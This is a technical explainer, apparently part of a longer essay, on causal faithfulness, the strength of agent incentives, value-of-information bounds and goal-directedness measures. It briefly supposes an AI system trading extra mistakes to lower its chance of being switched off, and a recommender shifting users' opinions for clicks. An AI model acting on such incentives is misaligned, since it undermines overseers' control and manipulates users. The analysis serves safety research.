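Whether there is an incentive on X depends on which values of d the definition covers. Carey and colleagues require only one d that changes expected utility, and it may differ from policy to policy. If a policy chooses D = 1 with probability q, then d = 0 changes expected utility by −q and d = 1 changes it by 1 − q. These cannot both be zero, so every policy meets the condition. Under this definition, there is therefore a control incentive on X, and for the same reason on Y, even though no decision in this problem is better than any other.

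The 2021 definition leaves d implicit, which allows other readings. If a single d had to produce a change under every optimal policy, X would have no incentive, because the policy that always picks that d produces no change. If every d had to produce a change, hardly any incentives would exist, because a deterministic policy's own choice never produces one. The first reading agrees with the 2020 definition whenever there is only one optimal policy, so the two can differ only when more than one policy is optimal.

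The published verdict makes sense as a statement about the route through X. In the two-copy picture from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, the copy that acts only through X could raise utility by one. If the designers later fixed Y at zero, utility would equal X and the agent would choose D = 1. But the verdict doesn't help predict which decision the agent will make now.

### The measure-zero defence

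The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens. In the window example, each linear model is a point in a three-dimensional space with coordinates $\beta_{AB}$, $\beta_{BC}$ and $\beta_{AC}$. Exact cancellation requires $\beta_{AC}=-\beta_{AB}\beta_{BC}$, and the points that satisfy this equation form a surface with zero volume. If the coefficients were drawn at random from any probability density, the probability of exact cancellation would therefore be zero.

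Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that this holds for every linear Gaussian network, in which each variable is a linear function of its parents plus normally distributed noise. Meek proved the same in 1995 for networks whose variables take finitely many values. In both classes, the unfaithful parameters have *Lebesgue measure zero*, the general term for zero volume.

The general argument considers one d-connection at a time. The two connected variables can be independent only if the parameters satisfy certain polynomial equations. At least one choice of parameters makes the variables dependent, so at least one of these equations does not hold everywhere. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with zero volume. A finite graph has finitely many d-connections, so the unfaithful parameters for all of them combined also have zero volume. This extends an existence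 proof for one choice of parameters to almost all choices. According to Boeken and colleagues, Meek's original existence proof relied on a property that binary distributions do not always have, and Meek published a correct proof in 1998.

### Typicality without a probability distribution

Boeken and colleagues extend the defence to networks of any form. The space of all such networks has no standard counterpart of volume, so they use closeness instead. They measure it by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that, among all distributions with the Markov property for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. *Open* means that a faithful distribution remains faithful after any sufficiently small change. *Dense* means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close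 to it.

The proof that the set of faithful distributions is open uses a 2024 result by Steffen Lauritzen that conditional independence is preserved under limits in total variation. A sequence of unfaithful distributions therefore can't converge to a faithful one.

The proof of density starts with an unfaithful network and mixes in a little of a faithful one. Each node follows its faithful mechanism with probability λ and its original mechanism otherwise. Each node needs its own random draw, because a single draw for the whole network would act as a hidden common cause and could break the Markov property. Mixing can also destroy dependence. For example, if X and Y always have the same sign in one network and opposite signs in the other, an even mixture can make them independent. But each dependence that faithfulness requires holds whenever a certain polynomial in λ is nonzero. That polynomial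 is nonzero at λ = 1, where the mixture is just the faithful network, so it can be zero at only finitely many values. The mixture is therefore faithful for every sufficiently small positive λ.

The theorem covers discrete, continuous and mixed variables. It also covers graphs with hidden variables, such as physical activity in the calorie example, if one requires faithfulness only among the observed variables. A companion theorem applies to the mechanisms themselves, compared at every possible value of the parents. This matters for causal models because an intervention can produce values that would otherwise never occur.

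The guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a narrower class of models, because the faithful networks near an unfaithful one may lie outside the class. Boeken and colleagues show that it still holds for two broad classes, provided the class contains at least one faithful network. The first is sufficiently regular exponential families, which include the linear Gaussian and finite discrete models. The second is networks whose conditional densities share an upper bound and a limit on how abruptly they change. The condition fails if a modeller considers only thermostats that offset the window perfectly. In that class $\beta_{AC}$ always equals $-\beta_{AB}\beta_{BC}$, so every model is unfaithful even though the other two coefficients can vary freely.

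The result also depends on how one measures closeness between distributions. Under *weak convergence*, distributions approach a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function approaches its average under the limit. When the conditioning variable is continuous, every distribution, however strong its dependence, is a limit of distributions that satisfy the conditional independence in question. Without further restrictions, the set of faithful distributions is therefore not open under weak convergence, meaning that a faithful distribution can have unfaithful ones arbitrarily close to it. This matters in practice because weak convergence is closely related to what one can test with data.

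A property that is typical in this topological sense can still fail with substantial probability. Boeken and colleagues mention the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set, which contains no interval but has a total length of one half within the interval from 0 to 1. Its complement is open and dense, yet a point drawn uniformly from the interval has only a one-half probability of falling in that complement.

### From independence to incentives

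Both defences concern independence, and they carry over to only some incentives. In a diagram with the arrows D → X → U and D → U, where D and X take finitely many values, the effect through X alone of switching from one decision to another is a polynomial in the probabilities and utilities. This polynomial is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Almost all parameters in this diagram therefore produce the control incentive that the graph admits.

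Value of information is different because, as in the coin example, it can be zero throughout a region. Add a constant c to the earlier illustration, so that one decision has a standing advantage:

$$U=D(aX+bW+c)$$

With W = X as before, an agent that sees X can expect the larger of |a + b| and |c|, and an agent that doesn't can expect |c|. The value of X is therefore |a + b| − |c|, or zero if that is negative. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, X has no value for any b between −1.2 and −0.8. Partial cancellation is enough, because the remaining effect is too weak to change the best decision. The measure-zero theorems do not imply that such false alarms are rare, because they concern whether variables are dependent, not whether the best decision changes.

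Even for independence, "measure zero" means "improbable" only if the parameters behave like random draws from a density. Boeken and colleagues note that the measure-zero result is useful for simulations, where researchers draw parameters at random. But an engineered system contains many copies, constants and exact formulas, such as the one that converts steps into distance. The linear Gaussian theorem requires every variable to have its own noise, so it does not cover a network with an exact copy. Designers may also set parameters so that effects cancel, as they might with a thermostat.

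The defence also does not cover effects that nearly cancel. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) describes the unfaithful distributions as a collection of surfaces inside a cube, but points out that the distributions that fail a stricter, "strong" version of faithfulness have nonzero volume. Even when exact cancellation has probability zero, an effect may be too small to matter, like the 0.1 that remained when b was −0.9.

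## How the size of an effect relates to the strength of an incentive

Whether a leftover effect of 0.1 matters depends on the other numbers in the decision problem. The graphical criteria use no numbers, so they can show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it would be. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 paper, and Carey considers it a limitation for safety work, where the exact response of one variable to another often matters. For example, a system might respond to a shutdown command by slowing down slightly instead of shutting down.

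Two of the three incentives have a natural size once the parameters are known. Value of information is itself a difference in expected utility. The size of a control incentive can be taken as the difference in expected utility that defines it, which was 0.4 clicks for the recommender's influence on opinion. That difference is hard to measure in a real system because the user cannot both see polarising posts and hold the opinions that neutral posts would have produced. Carey concludes that researchers will need either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

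### Effects that never change the decision

As in the coin example, an observation is worthless if one decision is best whatever it shows, even when no effects cancel. Suppose an agent can accept an offer (D = 1) or decline it (D = 0), X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

$$U=D(b+aX)$$

Here b is the average gain from accepting, and a is how much X changes that gain. An agent that cannot see X accepts if b is positive, and so expects the larger of b and 0. An agent that sees X accepts whenever b + aX is positive. The difference between them, which is the value of information of X, is

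$$\tfrac12\max(0,\,|a|-|b|)$$

If b = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the offer is worth either 0.9 or 0.1, so the agent should accept in both cases and gains nothing by looking.

Now let a and b be drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. X affects the value of the offer unless a = 0, which has probability zero. But X has no value of information when |a| is at most |b|, which happens half the time. In roughly another tenth of cases, its value of information is positive but less than 0.05.

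The figure of one half depends on the square chosen. If b ranged from −10 to 10 instead, X would have value in only 5% of cases. How often a graph gives a false alarm thus depends on how large the decision's stakes are compared with the observation's effect.

Response incentives disappear in the same region, because the best policy there ignores X, but control incentives have no such region. Suppose the recommender's expected clicks were 0.3 + 0.1D + 0.001O, where opinion O again equals D. Replacing the user's opinion would change clicks by 0.001, which is enough for an instrumental control incentive. Yet the system would show polarising posts even if opinions had no effect on clicks. So a control incentive may be present without changing what the agent does.

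### Three rates at which value shrinks

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) gives a general account of when an agent can ignore information, based on how the information moves the agent's beliefs. The *confidence set* contains the beliefs under which every choice that is best now would still be best. Information has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving the agent's belief out of this set.

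In one of their examples, an agent chooses among three options, and the payoffs depend on which of two states is true. If p is the probability of the second state, the expected payoffs are 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p, so the middle option is best for any p between 1/3 and 4/5. If the agent starts at p = 1/2, news that will move p to either 0.35 or 0.65 is quite informative but worthless, because the middle option remains best in both cases. News that will move p to either 0.1 or 0.9 is worth 0.475, because the agent would switch to the first option at 0.1 and the third at 0.9.

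In the next example, someone deciding how much insurance to buy is about to learn whether the probability of a loss is higher or lower than expected by ε. Insurance has a fixed fee, so buying none is best when the probability is below some threshold. When ε is small, the value of the news depends on the probability the person originally expected.

| Situation before the news | Value of the news | Effect of halving ε |
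|---|---|---|
| Clearly better not to insure | zero | none |
| Exactly undecided between insuring and not | proportional to ε | halves the value |
| Already insured, and choosing how much cover to buy | proportional to ε² | quarters the value |

In the last case, the news shifts the best amount of cover in proportion to ε. But the old amount was already close to the new optimum, so correcting it gains very little.

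Prediction under squared error follows the same quadratic rule. Suppose the grade predictor's utility is minus the squared error of its prediction, and grades are scaled to have a variance of 1. If X has correlation ρ with the grade and the best prediction is linear in X, observing X reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 1 − ρ², so the value of information is ρ². A correlation of 0.01 gives a value of 0.0001. In the offer example, by contrast, an undecided agent (b = 0) gains |a|/2 from seeing X, so an effect of 0.01 is worth 0.005. Dividing the effect by ten divides the value by ten for the undecided agent, but by a hundred for the predictor.

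A weak quadratic incentive can still produce a noticeable response. If X also has variance 1, the best prediction is ρX. With ρ = 0.1, observing X improves accuracy by only 1%, but a change of one standard deviation in X moves the prediction by a tenth of a standard deviation. If X is a sensitive attribute, the predictor's treatment of applicants depends on X much more than the predictor's accuracy does. A designer who wants to remove this dependence would therefore lose little accuracy.

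These rates apply when the news is always small. De Lara and Gossner also consider an agent watching for an event that is more frequent in one state than in the other, as a smoke alarm is more likely to sound when there is a fire. During a short watch, the agent will probably see nothing and its belief will hardly move, but a single event would move it a long way. If that is far enough to change the best choice, the value of a short watch is proportional to its length, even for an agent that starts out confident.

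### An upper bound on the value of information

A weakly informative variable can have only limited value. If learning X never changes the probability distribution of outcomes by more than ε in total variation, under any decision, then the value of information of X is at most εR, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility.

To prove this, fix a value x and a decision d. Moving a share ε of the probability can raise expected utility by at most εR, so

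$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,x]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid d]+\varepsilon R\ \le\ \max_{d'}\mathbb{E}[U\mid d']+\varepsilon R$$

The right-hand side is the best the agent can do without X, plus εR. Since the inequality holds for every x and every decision the agent might make after seeing x, it also holds on average. If the agent already observes other variables, the same argument applies separately to each combination of their values. When ε is zero, the bound is zero, consistent with the graphical criterion being sound.

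The bound cannot be made smaller without more information about the problem. Suppose a bettor wins R for guessing a coin flip correctly and nothing otherwise, and X is a hint that is right with probability ½ + ε. Following the hint raises expected winnings from R/2 to (½ + ε)R, a gain of exactly εR.

If X is usually uninformative but occasionally very informative, ε can be large even though X is seldom useful. The proof then allows a tighter bound, which uses the average shift over the values of X instead of the largest. De Lara and Gossner similarly prove that the value of information is at most a constant times the expected distance between the agent's new belief and the confidence set. Their bound is zero if the new belief is always in that set, whereas εR is positive whenever X is informative.

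The same reasoning applies to control. If giving X the value it would have had under another decision shifts the distribution of outcomes by at most ε, expected utility changes by at most εR. An analyst who can estimate ε and R can therefore bound the strength of an incentive that the graph permits. This requires some numbers, but far fewer than a full model would.

### How tiny incentives decide behaviour

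An incentive can determine an agent's behaviour even when the upper bound on its size is low. Suppose two posts have the same direct click rate, but one gains an extra 0.001 clicks by changing the user's opinions. A recommender that maximises clicks will choose that post every time.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. If two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make one of them the only optimal action. A policy that had chosen each action half the time then switches to choosing that one every time, so the change in behaviour does not shrink with the change in reward.

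If the parameters are random draws from a density, an exact tie is as improbable as exact cancellation, but near-ties are common when the agent has many options. Suppose a recommender has 1,000 candidate posts whose direct click rates are spread at random between 0 and 0.1. On average, the best post leads the second best by only about 0.0001, and about ten posts are within 0.001 of the top of the range. An effect on opinion worth 0.001 clicks will then often decide which post the user sees.

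Small gains can also accumulate over many decisions. Suppose one post permanently changes a user's opinion, and this raises the click rate on each of the next 1,000 posts by 0.001. The change adds one click in total, which is more than any difference in direct appeal between two posts. A recommender that maximises total clicks would show this post even if nobody clicked on it. This happens only if the effect persists. If each post affected only its own clicks, adding up 1,000 decisions would multiply every consideration equally and leave the best choices unchanged.

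The same arithmetic applies when the agent has to give up utility to get information. An observation that adds 0.0001 per prediction is not worth giving up 1 for a single prediction, but it is if the agent can use it for 100,000 predictions.

A large R has a similar effect. Suppose an AI system loses one unit of reward for an ordinary mistake and 10,000 units if someone switches it off. An action that lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points is worth 10 units, so the system would make nine extra mistakes to get that reduction. An analyst who looked only at the probability might dismiss the effect as negligible.

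### What noisy training can pick up

These examples assume an agent that maximises utility exactly. One objection is that training uses finite and noisy data, so a real system may never learn about such a small gain. Suppose a learner counts clicks to compare two posts whose true click rates are 0.300 and 0.301. It needs to show each post about 1.7 million times for the difference to be twice its standard error, and a small website will never collect that much data.

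A large platform might have that much data, and it doesn't need that much for every post. If polarising posts share features that the system can recognise, it can learn about them together, so 1,700 such posts shown 1,000 times each are about as informative as one post shown 1.7 million times. The objection is therefore strongest for effects specific to one situation and weaker for those that recur throughout the training data.

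*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses a version of a standard model for agents that fall between perfect optimisation and indifference. The agent chooses each decision with probability proportional to exp(β𝔼[U]), where a higher β means it picks better options more reliably. If one of two posts has an expected utility 0.001 higher than the other, an agent with β = 100 chooses it 52.5% of the time, an agent with β = 1,000 chooses it 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 10,000 almost always chooses it. An incentive that has no visible effect on a weak optimiser can therefore control the behaviour of a stronger one, even when the diagram and parameters are the same.

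In a trained system, things that have no effect on utility may also break ties. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to reach a goal (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). In one set of grids, two paths were equally short, and one contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

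In other grids with a useless key, the model collected it in only 17% of runs, but three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model may have moved towards keys because they usually matter in games of this kind. An observer who inferred incentives from the model's choices might conclude that it gained something from keys.

### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

Since the graph cannot supply the strength of an incentive, researchers have tried to measure related quantities from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the formula is

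$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}^D)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here n is the number of possible decisions. The maximum is over a family of model policies π′, which contains the most random policy for each attainable level of expected utility. Because these policies range from incompetent to competent, an agent can score above zero without being optimal.

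In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and sees which side the cheese is on. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two options.

MEG agrees with the graphical criterion for control in that an agent always scores zero for a utility function its decisions cannot affect. But multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score. This is sensible, since rescaling utility does not change which policies are best, but it means that MEG does not measure how much utility is at stake. The recommender that chose a post for an extra 0.001 clicks would score 0.69, the same as if it had gained half a click.

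The measure is also harder to apply to an intermediate variable, such as opinion, than to the final goal. An agent may want the intermediate variable to take different values in different circumstances, in which case the agent's behaviour might not look directed at that variable. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of intermediate variables d-separates the decision from the goal, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards them as towards the goal. The original content recommender doesn't meet this condition because posts also affect clicks directly, so a high score for clicks would not imply a high score for opinions.

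The method requires running different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. A low score may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong variables, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating it as proof that the agent has no goal.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how much of its ability an agent uses. They compare an agent's average return $G_\pi$ with that of a random policy, $G_0$, and with the return $G_c$ it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

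$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{G_\pi-G_0}{G_c-G_0}$$

The estimate of $G_c$ comes from testing the language model on the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves that standard deviation, so further measurements have positive value of information.

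All eight models tested took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. So an agent may not collect valuable information even when it could do so with almost no effort. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

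Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what its measured abilities allowed. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) detected no effect of incentive wording in prompts across 240 runs and two models (p = 0.62). Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but this result concerns what the models were able to do and is not evidence that they had a stronger incentive.

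### Testing whether an outcome was a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) measures something closer to a control incentive. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money would have no reason to do so if the money were coming anyway, so they intend to get the money. The fire also destroys a neighbour's car, but that loss is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not remove the reason for the fire.

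This suggests testing for intent by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour, which does not require knowing the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

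However, any change in behaviour counts as evidence of intent under the test, whatever its cause. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, but they can differ for particular parameters. In the original recommender, polarising posts earn 0.8 clicks, of which 0.1 comes from their direct appeal and 0.4 from changed opinions. If neutral posts were guaranteed to lead to the same opinions, they would earn 0.7. Polarising posts would still earn more, so by the simple definition the recommender does not intend to change opinions, even though it has a control incentive worth 0.4 clicks.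 If polarising posts had no direct advantage, an effect on opinions worth 0.001 clicks would be enough for intention.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition to handle an agent with several reasons for acting, none sufficient alone. Under the refined definition, what the recommender intends depends on how the modeller draws the graph. If the direct appeal of the posts has its own node, guaranteeing both the appeal and the opinions makes neutral posts as good as polarising ones, but guaranteeing only one does not, so the recommender intends both. Adding this node changes neither the system nor its payoffs.

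## Strong faithfulness and how much of parameter space it excludes

Exact cancellation, as in the window example, can make an algorithm leave a real arrow out of a diagram it learns from data, so that the diagram gives a false assurance. When data are limited, near-cancellation can do the same.

The PC algorithm, a widely used method for learning causal graphs, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes a connection if it finds that the two variables appear independent given some set of the others. It then works out some of the arrows' directions, mainly by identifying colliders. In a linear Gaussian model, two variables are independent given a set of others exactly when their *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after accounting for that set, is zero.

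The algorithm has only a sample, so it must test whether each partial correlation could be zero. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level detects a partial correlation of 0.01 about 6% of the time, barely above its false positive rate. With 100,000 observations, it detects one 89% of the time. A large direct effect can leave a correlation this small if another route nearly cancels it. For example, if opening the window has a direct effect of −0.5 on the room's temperature and an effect of +0.49 through the heating, the algorithm will usually delete the arrow from window to temperature unless the sample is very large.

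### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A learning method is *pointwise consistent* if its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true model. It is *uniformly consistent* if the highest probability of error over all models goes to zero. For a model M and n observations, the two conditions are

$$\text{Pointwise:}\quad \lim_{n\to\infty}P^n_M(\text{error})=0\ \text{ for every } M$$

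$$\text{Uniform:}\quad \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_M\,P^n_M(\text{error})=0$$

Under pointwise consistency, a large enough sample keeps the probability of error below a chosen level, such as 5%, but how large it must be depends on the model, which the analyst doesn't know. Under uniform consistency, a single sample size is enough for every model under consideration.

The PC algorithm is pointwise consistent for faithful linear Gaussian models. Boeken and colleagues show that, with a suitable independence test, it is also consistent for an open and dense set of the models whose conditional densities are bounded and do not change too abruptly.

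Uniform consistency is harder to get. Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no informative method is uniformly consistent under the Markov property and faithfulness alone when the causal order of the variables is unknown, even if there are no hidden common causes. (A method that always answers "no conclusion" is never wrong, but it is not informative.) Faithfulness excludes exact cancellation but allows models arbitrarily close to it. At any sample size, some of these models produce data that look as if they came from a different graph.

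Zhang and Spirtes illustrate the problem with four variables in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). In one model, X₁ and X₂ are independent causes of X₃, which in turn causes X₄ with a strength of, say, 0.5. In a second model, X₄ causes X₃, so changing X₃ has no effect on X₄. The collider at X₃ distinguishes the first model from the second, but if the arrows from X₁ and X₂ are weak enough, the two models generate almost identical data, and an analyst may be unable to tell an effect of 0.5 from no effect.

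Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency by assuming *λ-strong-faithfulness*. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, a Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph G if, for any variables X and Y and any set Z of other variables,

$$X\not\perp_G Y\mid Z\iff |\rho_{XY\cdot Z}|>\lambda$$

where $\rho_{XY\cdot Z}$ is the partial correlation of X and Y given Z. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary faithfulness.

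The proof relies on the number of partial correlations to test being finite. Under the assumption, each is either exactly zero or larger than λ in size. The amount of data needed to tell these two cases apart depends on λ but not on which model is true. With enough data, the tests therefore identify every d-separation, and so the *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that share those d-separations. The argument still works with hidden common causes, but the graphs it identifies are then less specific.

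The sampling error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Reducing this error to half of λ requires about 400 observations if λ = 0.1, 40,000 if λ = 0.01, and four million if λ = 0.001. A smaller λ therefore makes strong faithfulness easier to satisfy but requires much more data.

The assumption rules out weak arrows as well as near-cancellations, and for some graphs no distribution can satisfy it when λ is large. For example, Zhang and Spirtes point out that three independent causes of the same variable cannot all have correlations with it above √3/3, or about 0.58. They also show that, if the parameters are drawn at random from a density, choosing a small enough λ makes the probability of violating the assumption as low as one likes. Whether the assumption is realistic therefore depends on how small λ has to be.

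### Six surfaces in a three-node model

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues studied this question in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They begin with three variables, each of which affects all the later ones:

$$X_1=\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=a_{12}X_1+\varepsilon_2,\qquad X_3=a_{13}X_1+a_{23}X_2+\varepsilon_3$$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the window example, X₁ is the window, X₂ the heating and X₃ the temperature. If each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, every model is a point in a cube.

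This graph has no d-separations, so faithfulness requires all six possible covariances to be nonzero:

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_2)&=a_{12}\\
\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_3)&=a_{13}+a_{12}a_{23}\\
\operatorname{cov}(X_2,X_3)&=a_{12}^2a_{23}+a_{12}a_{13}+a_{23}\\
\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_2\mid X_3)&\propto a_{13}a_{23}-a_{12}\\
\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_3\mid X_2)&\propto a_{13}\\
\operatorname{cov}(X_2,X_3\mid X_1)&\propto a_{23}
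\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the expression omits a nonzero factor, which doesn't affect where the covariance vanishes.

Each covariance vanishes on a surface inside the cube. Three surfaces are flat, and on each of them one arrow has strength zero. The other three are curved, and a model on one of them can have all three arrows strong. For example, if a₁₃ = 0.8, a₂₃ = 0.7 and a₁₂ = 0.56, then X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃. The PC algorithm would delete the arrow between them even though X₁ has a substantial effect on X₂.

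The surfaces have no volume, but λ-strong-faithfulness also excludes the points near them. For the second covariance, these are the points where

$$|\operatorname{cov}(X_1,X_3)|\le\lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(X_1)\operatorname{var}(X_3)}$$

This turns the surface into a slab whose thickness is proportional to λ and varies somewhat from place to place. For λ = 0.01, each of the six slabs fills between 1.0% and 1.4% of the cube, by direct calculation. Together they fill at most about 6.7%, and slightly less after accounting for overlaps.

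### Trees, rings and parallel routes

Larger graphs have many more partial correlations that could be close to zero. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 partial correlations. The polynomials that define the surfaces also become more complicated, so the surfaces can curve more and take up more of parameter space.

Uhler and colleagues calculated lower bounds on the excluded share for three kinds of graph, with every coefficient uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

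| Graph with p nodes | Lower bound on the excluded share | Value for p = 10, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | $1-(1-\lambda)^{p-1}$ | 0.09 |
| Ring | $1-(1-\lambda)^{p+\binom{p-1}{2}}$ | 0.37 |
| Bipartite graph | $1-(1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$ | above 0.999 |

In these trees, all arrows point away from a single root and only one path connects any two nodes. A partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to zero is proportional to the product of the coefficients along that path, so it can be zero only if one of those coefficients is zero. The bound covers the models in which at least one of the p − 1 arrows has a coefficient smaller than λ in absolute value.

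In a ring, the arrows don't all point the same way round, so there is no causal loop. Two routes connect any two nodes, and their effects can cancel. With ten nodes, these cancellations add 36 curved surfaces to the ten flat ones.

In the bipartite graph, the first node affects eight intermediate nodes, each of which affects the last, as when a decision influences utility through eight separate consequences. The many combinations of routes raise the exponent in the bound to 1,032.

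The bounds for rings and bipartite graphs are less secure than the one for trees. In a tree, each slab involves a different coefficient, so the shares combine like the probabilities of independent events. The curved surfaces for rings and bipartite graphs have coefficients in common, but the published proof combines their shares in the same way, without calculating how much the surfaces overlap. The simulations are therefore an important check, and they agree closely with the bound for bipartite graphs.

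Uhler and colleagues also generated random graphs, 10,000 for each combination of size and density, again with uniformly distributed coefficients. For ten nodes with an average of two neighbours each, the share that violated λ-strong-faithfulness was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.001. So in most of these sparse graphs, at least one relation would be too weak to detect reliably even with millions of observations. The share rose with more nodes or arrows.

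The PC algorithm doesn't need all of these relations. When the researchers counted only those between directly connected nodes, with conditioning sets no larger than the greatest number of neighbours of any node, the excluded share fell slightly, mostly in sparse graphs.

If weak arrows caused all the violations, the algorithm would miss only the effects that matter least. To test whether they did, the researchers excluded all coefficients smaller than 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the violations in trees and reduced them less in rings. It made hardly any difference in bipartite graphs or dense random graphs, where strong effects can cancel in many ways.

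### A single relation is much less likely to vanish

The simulations count a model as a violation if *any* of thousands of relations comes too close to zero, but an incentive usually depends on only one or a few relations. These results therefore do not show that about 90% of ten-node systems have misleading incentives.

Whether opening the window has an overall effect on the temperature depends only on a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. For any values of a₁₂ and a₂₃, this sum is within ε of zero only if a₁₃ lies within ε of −a₁₂a₂₃, which is an interval of length 2ε. Since a₁₃ is uniform over a range of length 2, the probability is about ε, or 1% for ε = 0.01. It is slightly lower because the interval sometimes extends beyond the edge of the range. Adding unrelated variables to the diagram doesn't change this probability, although it makes a violation somewhere in the diagram more likely.

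The correction is smaller when the diagram comes from data. The PC algorithm deletes an arrow if *any* of its tests for that pair finds no dependence. The three-node model has two tests per arrow. At λ = 0.01, the chance that at least one of the partial correlations is too small is between about 1.9% and 2.3%, depending on the arrow. With ten nodes, each pair can have up to 256 tests. A learned arrow is therefore more fragile than a single effect in a known diagram, but much less fragile than the whole graph.

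### When one relation is often close to zero

The probability is proportional to ε only if the surface is smooth. In *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012), Lin, Uhler and colleagues analyse *singular points*, such as those where a surface crosses itself. The slab is much thicker near these points. For small λ, the volume of the slab around a single surface is approximately

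$$V(\lambda)\approx C\,\lambda^{\ell}(-\ln\lambda)^{m-1}$$

where C, ℓ and m depend on the surface and on the distribution of the coefficients. A smooth surface has ℓ = m = 1, so its volume is simply proportional to λ. A smaller ℓ or a larger m makes the slab larger.

For example, the size of an effect along a chain of arrows is the product of the coefficients. With two arrows, the surface where the product xy vanishes consists of two lines that cross at the origin. With uniform coefficients, the probability that the effect is smaller than 0.01 is 1% for one arrow, 5.6% for two, 16% for three and 95% for nine. The effect weakens with each arrow, without any cancellation. The tree bound can therefore be loose. A chain of ten nodes is a tree, and at λ = 0.01, λ-strong-faithfulness excludes at least 95% of such chains, while the bound gives 9%.

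If the graph implies a control incentive that runs through many intermediate steps, the effect is therefore quite likely to be tiny. The PC algorithm may still recover the chain, because it can detect each arrow from the correlation between neighbouring nodes.

Colliders can produce even weaker dependence. In a linear version of the burglar alarm example, a burglar and an earthquake affect the alarm, and the alarm affects the security company's call. Given the alarm, the dependence between burglar and earthquake is proportional to the product of their two coefficients, and it is below 0.01 in at least 5.6% of models. Given only the call, the dependence is also proportional to the square of the call's coefficient, and it is below 0.01 in at least 32% of models. An observation whose value depends on such a path may be worth very little even if no two effects cancel.

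Lin and colleagues showed that complete graphs with up to six nodes, in which an arrow joins every pair of nodes, have no singular points. *Partial correlation hypersurfaces in Gaussian graphical models* (2018) gives a more general condition on the graph that guarantees a smooth surface.

### How much depends on the uniform distribution

All these percentages assume uniformly distributed coefficients, and nobody has shown that coefficients in real systems are distributed this way. Uhler and colleagues note that every surface passes through the origin, where all coefficients are zero. A distribution with more weight near the origin would therefore give more violations, and one with more weight near the edges of the cube would give fewer.

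The effect can be large even for a single relation. If the three coefficients in the window example came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability that a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ is within 0.01 of zero would be about 8% instead of 1%. If engineers had chosen a₁₃ to offset the other route, the probability could be close to 100%.

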